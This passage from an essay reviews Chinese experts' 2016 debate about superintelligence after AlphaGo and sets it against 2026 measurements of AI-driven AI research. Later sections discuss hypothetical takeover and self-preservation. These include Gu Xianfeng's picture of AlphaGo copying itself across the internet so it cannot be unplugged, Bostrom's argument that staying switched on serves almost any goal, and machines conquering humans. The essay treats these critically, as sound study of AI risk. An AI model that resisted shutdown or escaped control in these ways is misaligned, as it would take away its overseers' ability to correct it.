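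Huang gave a similar range when asked about Hawking and Musk signing the open letter. He said it would happen, "optimistically speaking", in almost 15 to 30 years (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2019). Wang had written that mainstream AI research never accepted singularity theory, and Huang reached much the same date without Kurzweil's theory. He based his estimate on imitating the brain, an approach Urban had also listed.

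Huang was more hopeful than Urban about the result. According to Logogram, he thought a super brain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity might merge into a grander stage of evolution. That hope assumes that a more intelligent machine would also have better aims, which Bostrom's argument about intelligence and goals gives reason to doubt. Huang said it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils", and admitted that he might be too optimistic.

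## Chinese experts on superintelligence after AlphaGo, 2016

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four of the five games. Go was almost the last board game at which people still beat machines. Zhou Zhihua (周志华), a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, explained to Zhu Shiqi of ifeng why Go is hard for computers. Each of the 361 points on the board can be black, white or empty, which allows about 10^172 arrangements, far more than the roughly 10^80 elementary particles in the universe and too many for any computer to search. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick promising moves and judge positions, and searched ahead only from those moves. The networks had learned from human games and from games AlphaGo played against itself.

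Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, two of China's most famous Go players, had publicly predicted that Lee would win easily, and Lee had said he would count even one lost game as a failure. His defeat came as a shock. Wang Fei-Yue (王飞跃), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in *平行哲学* ("Parallel philosophy", 2021) that AlphaGo had made the world suddenly aware of AI's power. People asked what would stop a machine that could beat Lee from overtaking humans at everything else.

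The Chinese experts who took up that question in 2016 were responding to the general alarm. Neither Zhou nor the other academics who wrote or gave interviews on the question cited Urban's essay. William Wang had attacked the essay by name in 2015, but he didn't mention it when ifeng interviewed him about the match.

### What ifeng's scientists found normal

On 9 March, the day of the first game, ifeng reported in a headline that a scientist called it quite normal for robots to surpass humans. The scientist, Zhou, had spoken before he knew the result. He said that robots are tools, and that tools have long outdone people in some respects. Cars run faster than we do, and computers calculate faster and remember more accurately. The headline dropped "in some respects", so readers of Urban could take it for a calm forecast of superintelligence.

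Zhou expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, and Wang thought 4–1 most likely. A Google engineer had said that Lee might play a thousand practice games a year, while AlphaGo could play a million a day. Zhou thought this mattered little. When two programs learn by playing each other, he argued, each gives the other examples to learn from, but this helps only while both are good and play differently. As they improve they become more alike, and the number of available games by top players then limits how good they can get. Two children with the lowest amateur dan rank might climb one rank by playing each other, but not three or four, even with ten million games a day.

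AlphaGo won anyway, and DeepMind later showed that self-play could go much further than Zhou thought. In October 2017 it published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

The mistake matters because Zhou based his reassurance about AI in general on the same kind of judgement. He said serious AI research could not threaten people, because it is a science, its products have theoretical limits, and researchers know what a given technique can achieve. He had just inferred from the published techniques that AlphaGo could not reach Lee's level. He allowed that Google might be holding something back, but this caveat offers little reassurance to the public, which has to rely on what companies publish.

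Zhou also compared AI to aircraft, saying engineers know that a plane will never mate with a real bird and produce chicks, however far they develop it. The comparison works against the idea that a machine will turn into a living creature. But planes fly faster than birds without being alive, and Urban was worried about what a machine could do.

Wang told ifeng that he did not believe in the "AI threat theory" at all. He said that people need not fear machines more intelligent than themselves, because people write the programs. He quoted a saying in the field, 有多少人工，就有多少智能, which puns on 人工 ("artificial", but also "human labour") and means roughly that you get as much intelligence as the human work you put in. But AlphaGo's programmers could not have beaten Lee themselves, so a program can be better at a task than the people who wrote it.

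He was more careful about artificial general intelligence, which he called impossible "at present". He gave the example of IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its designers had fitted it so closely to the quiz that IBM had great difficulty adapting it to medical data. He said AlphaGo could not be moved directly to other tasks either. This was a fair description of both systems, and readers could check it again in later years, unlike his remark about programmers.

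Some ifeng readers were less interested in such distinctions. Within an hour of Lee's resignation, one wrote that beating the machine was easy because you could unplug it. Another replied that the contest was about skill at Go, and that you might as well smash it with a hammer. Two days later, a reader in Sichuan asked whether it would also be normal for a robot to kill you.

### Had the singularity already happened?

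The most alarming answer came from Gu Xianfeng (顾险峰), a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York, in the journal *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报). Gu, who had felt a nameless fear after the match, wrote that most scientists thought the singularity was far off, because AI had overtaken people only where the goals and rules are clear, and much of ordinary life depends on intuition and taste. He thought they had misidentified the singularity, which he defined as the moment when a computer can design a better computer, or a program can produce a stronger one. After that, machines would improve explosively, and human intervention would no longer play the leading role. He wrote that deep learning had already come close to this point or passed it.

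Gu's reason was that a deep neural network changes itself as it learns from data, by adjusting the strength of its connections. Its ability can therefore rise very quickly even though, as he admitted, the basic learning mechanism improves little. He called AlphaGo a new species that never stops evolving.

That admission undermines most of the claim. Learning a lot of chemistry does not in itself make a student better at learning, and I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that gets better at making better machines. DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaGo's learning procedure, and AlphaGo could not rewrite it, so it had not passed the singularity by Gu's own definition.

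In the next issue Deng Zhidong (邓志东), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who builds self-driving cars, said in an interview that the singularity had not come and that people need not fear it. He did not mention Gu. Deng divided AI into three stages. Perceptual AI recognises objects and speech, and in his view had reached roughly human level by learning from large amounts of data. Cognitive AI would come close to human thinking, and researchers were still struggling towards it. Creative AI would need something like sudden insight, and nobody had begun work on it. He attributed AlphaGo's success to data from tens of millions of games, and warned against making too much of it.

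Deng and Gu disagreed partly because they defined the singularity differently. Deng took it to mean a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence in general. A program that was very good at AI research but poor at everything else would meet Gu's definition but not Deng's. Whether such a program is possible depends on how much insight AI research requires, which neither of them discussed.

Deng also had a different purpose, which was to win more state support for AI while the government was drafting a three-year plan for it. He wanted China to overtake its rivals, particularly in driverless cars. He called the new period the era of "weak AI plus", meaning narrow AI that spreads through one industry after another. Neither predicting a machine apocalypse nor calling the technology trivial would have helped his case for state support.

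The interviewer, Zhu Yehua (祝叶华), wrote that the matches had brought "singularity theory" back to public attention, and explained the theory in terms very close to Wang's from 2015. Both define the singularity as the time when machines reach "strong AI" and overtake people, and both quote the same prediction by Vernor Vinge. Zhu may have used Wang's article, or Zhu and Wang may both have used an encyclopaedia. If Zhu used Wang's article, the rebuttal of Urban influenced this debate more visibly than Urban's essay did. Whatever the source, the copy is careless and dates Vinge's prediction to 1933 instead of 1993.

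### AI that improves AI, ten years later

People can test Gu's definition, which makes it more useful than his verdict. By late 2026 several AI companies were measuring how much their systems contributed to building the next ones.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents' success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Because the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, the 46% figure does not mean that AI did nearly half of OpenAI's research, and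 OpenAI still described people as central to the work.

Google was more sceptical about its own progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Automating one part of a project can have a limited effect on the total time. If writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project still takes 64% as long as before, because the other 60% has not changed. If researchers must also wait for computing time, they gain even less.

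A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, though part of the difference is in how the term is used. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses it for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Gu had used it to mean that scientists no longer play the leading part.

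The best evidence on Gu's side comes from Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment by the independent evaluator METR. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. This bears directly on the old objection to Good's argument, that each gain in intelligence may be much harder than the last. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

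The most direct test of Gu's idea gave a weaker result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had just published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars of computing time on experiments, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

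In 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work of building stronger AI, while people still directed it. Gu was wrong that deep learning had passed this point in 2016, and saying it had "come close" was at best very premature. Deng's calm was only partly justified. He was right about AlphaGo, but he thought creative AI was beyond anything researchers had begun to work on, and AI agents have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

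### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

Zhai Zhenming (翟振明), a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, and his doctoral student Peng Xiaoyun (彭晓芸) gave a different reason for calm in a June 2016 essay on how "strong AI" will change the world. They argued that AlphaGo "learns" only metaphorically and remains a tool. In their view, it lacks both intentionality, the capacity of a thought to be about something, and qualia, the felt quality of experience. They wrote that a program like it might well pass the Turing test and still have neither. They also argued that present machines could get out of control only in the way that aircraft, dams and nuclear power stations can.

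Unlike Deng, Zhai and Peng used "strong AI" in the philosophers' sense, for a machine with a mind. They suspected that such a mind would require quantum mechanics. They also knew the case for worry at first hand, since six of their 23 notes cite the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That edition came out in 2015, so a Chinese academic could find the argument without reading Urban.

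Yu Hai (于海) was blunter about this premise at a 2016 public discussion, later printed in Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2017). An engineer had asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu answered that the prediction assumes the inorganic beings are conscious and fails completely without that assumption.

AlphaGo is a counterexample. It presumably felt nothing and did not know what Go was, but it countered Lee's plans and his attempts to escape, and beat him four times. To resist people, a system needs a goal, a good enough model of what they will do, and some means of acting. It does not need consciousness, which is why Urban could leave that out of the story of Turry. Zhai and Peng's comparison does not hold because a failing dam has none of these three things and cannot plan around engineers' repairs.

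Zhai and Peng might reply that a machine without real understanding could never plan in the open world, where the rules are much less clear than in Go. This doubt is serious, but they had already granted that a mindless program could pass for human in conversation, so they cannot easily insist that lacking a mind must limit what a machine can do.

Gu had dealt with the same objection by redefining the self. He proposed that if a system protects itself and resists harm, we may say that it has a self, and by that test even a computer virus has a simple one. He imagined AlphaGo with a virus's drive to copy itself, spread across the internet like Bitcoin so that nobody could unplug it. The comparison with Bitcoin is weak, because Bitcoin survives through thousands of people who choose to run it, often for money, and AlphaGo needed far more computing power than a virus can steal unnoticed. Gu's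 scenario also required somebody to add the drive to survive, and he wondered whether it would be evil scientists, terrorists or a company like Google or Baidu. Bostrom argued that nobody has to add it, because staying switched on helps a machine achieve almost any goal.

Later Chinese work on safety did not treat consciousness as a requirement for AI to be dangerous. In 2021, Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎) and colleagues, including Huang Tiejun, who wrote the 2015 "super brain" article, listed three sources of risk from AGI: models that nobody can interpret, algorithms or hardware that fail, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control.

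The other half of Zhai and Peng's essay depends more on consciousness. They wrote that if people built a machine with a mind, it would deserve the same rights and dignity as a human being, and we should regard it as our descendant. Even if these descendants conquered us, they argued, it would be like earlier conquests, in which new people defeated old ones, and not the end of humanity. This argument offers little comfort to the conquered, and it assumes that the machines would have minds much like ours and lives worth living. If Turry has no conscious experience, humanity would have no descendants after Turry covered the Earth in paper.

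With existing machines, Zhai and Peng were more worried that a few people would control the technology and use it against everyone else's freedom. Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), a prominent technology investor, made a related point in the *New York Times* in June 2017. According to *Science & Technology Review*, he thought AI's greatest threat was to the world's economic balance and the distribution of power among countries.

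### Alarm by WeChat

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯), a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, had little patience with any of the scares. He complained in 2017 that since he started using WeChat the year before, friends and relatives had been forwarding him sensational headlines about AI. He had also heard two radio presenters say that a Facebook programmer had found two computers talking in their own language, and that a superintelligence was upgrading itself by the second until somebody shouted to pull out the plug. Zhu compared all this to the party game in which a message gets more distorted as players whisper it down a line, and said that people end up frightening themselves.

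He did not mention Urban, and he was complaining about headlines, whereas Xie Xiongmaojun had translated a very long essay in full. But the WeChat title announcing AI's arrival at the singularity would have fitted his description well.

Zhu thought that the AI of the time was like a parrot, which repeats what it hears without connecting it to the world. He wanted researchers to study a crow in Japan that had taught itself to crack nuts. It dropped them in front of cars, worked out what the traffic lights meant, and waited for the pedestrian signal before it walked out to eat. It learned this without millions of labelled examples, and its brain ran on perhaps a fifth of a watt. He wrote that the crow proved a solution existed and researchers only had to find it, so he did not conclude that real machine intelligence was far away.
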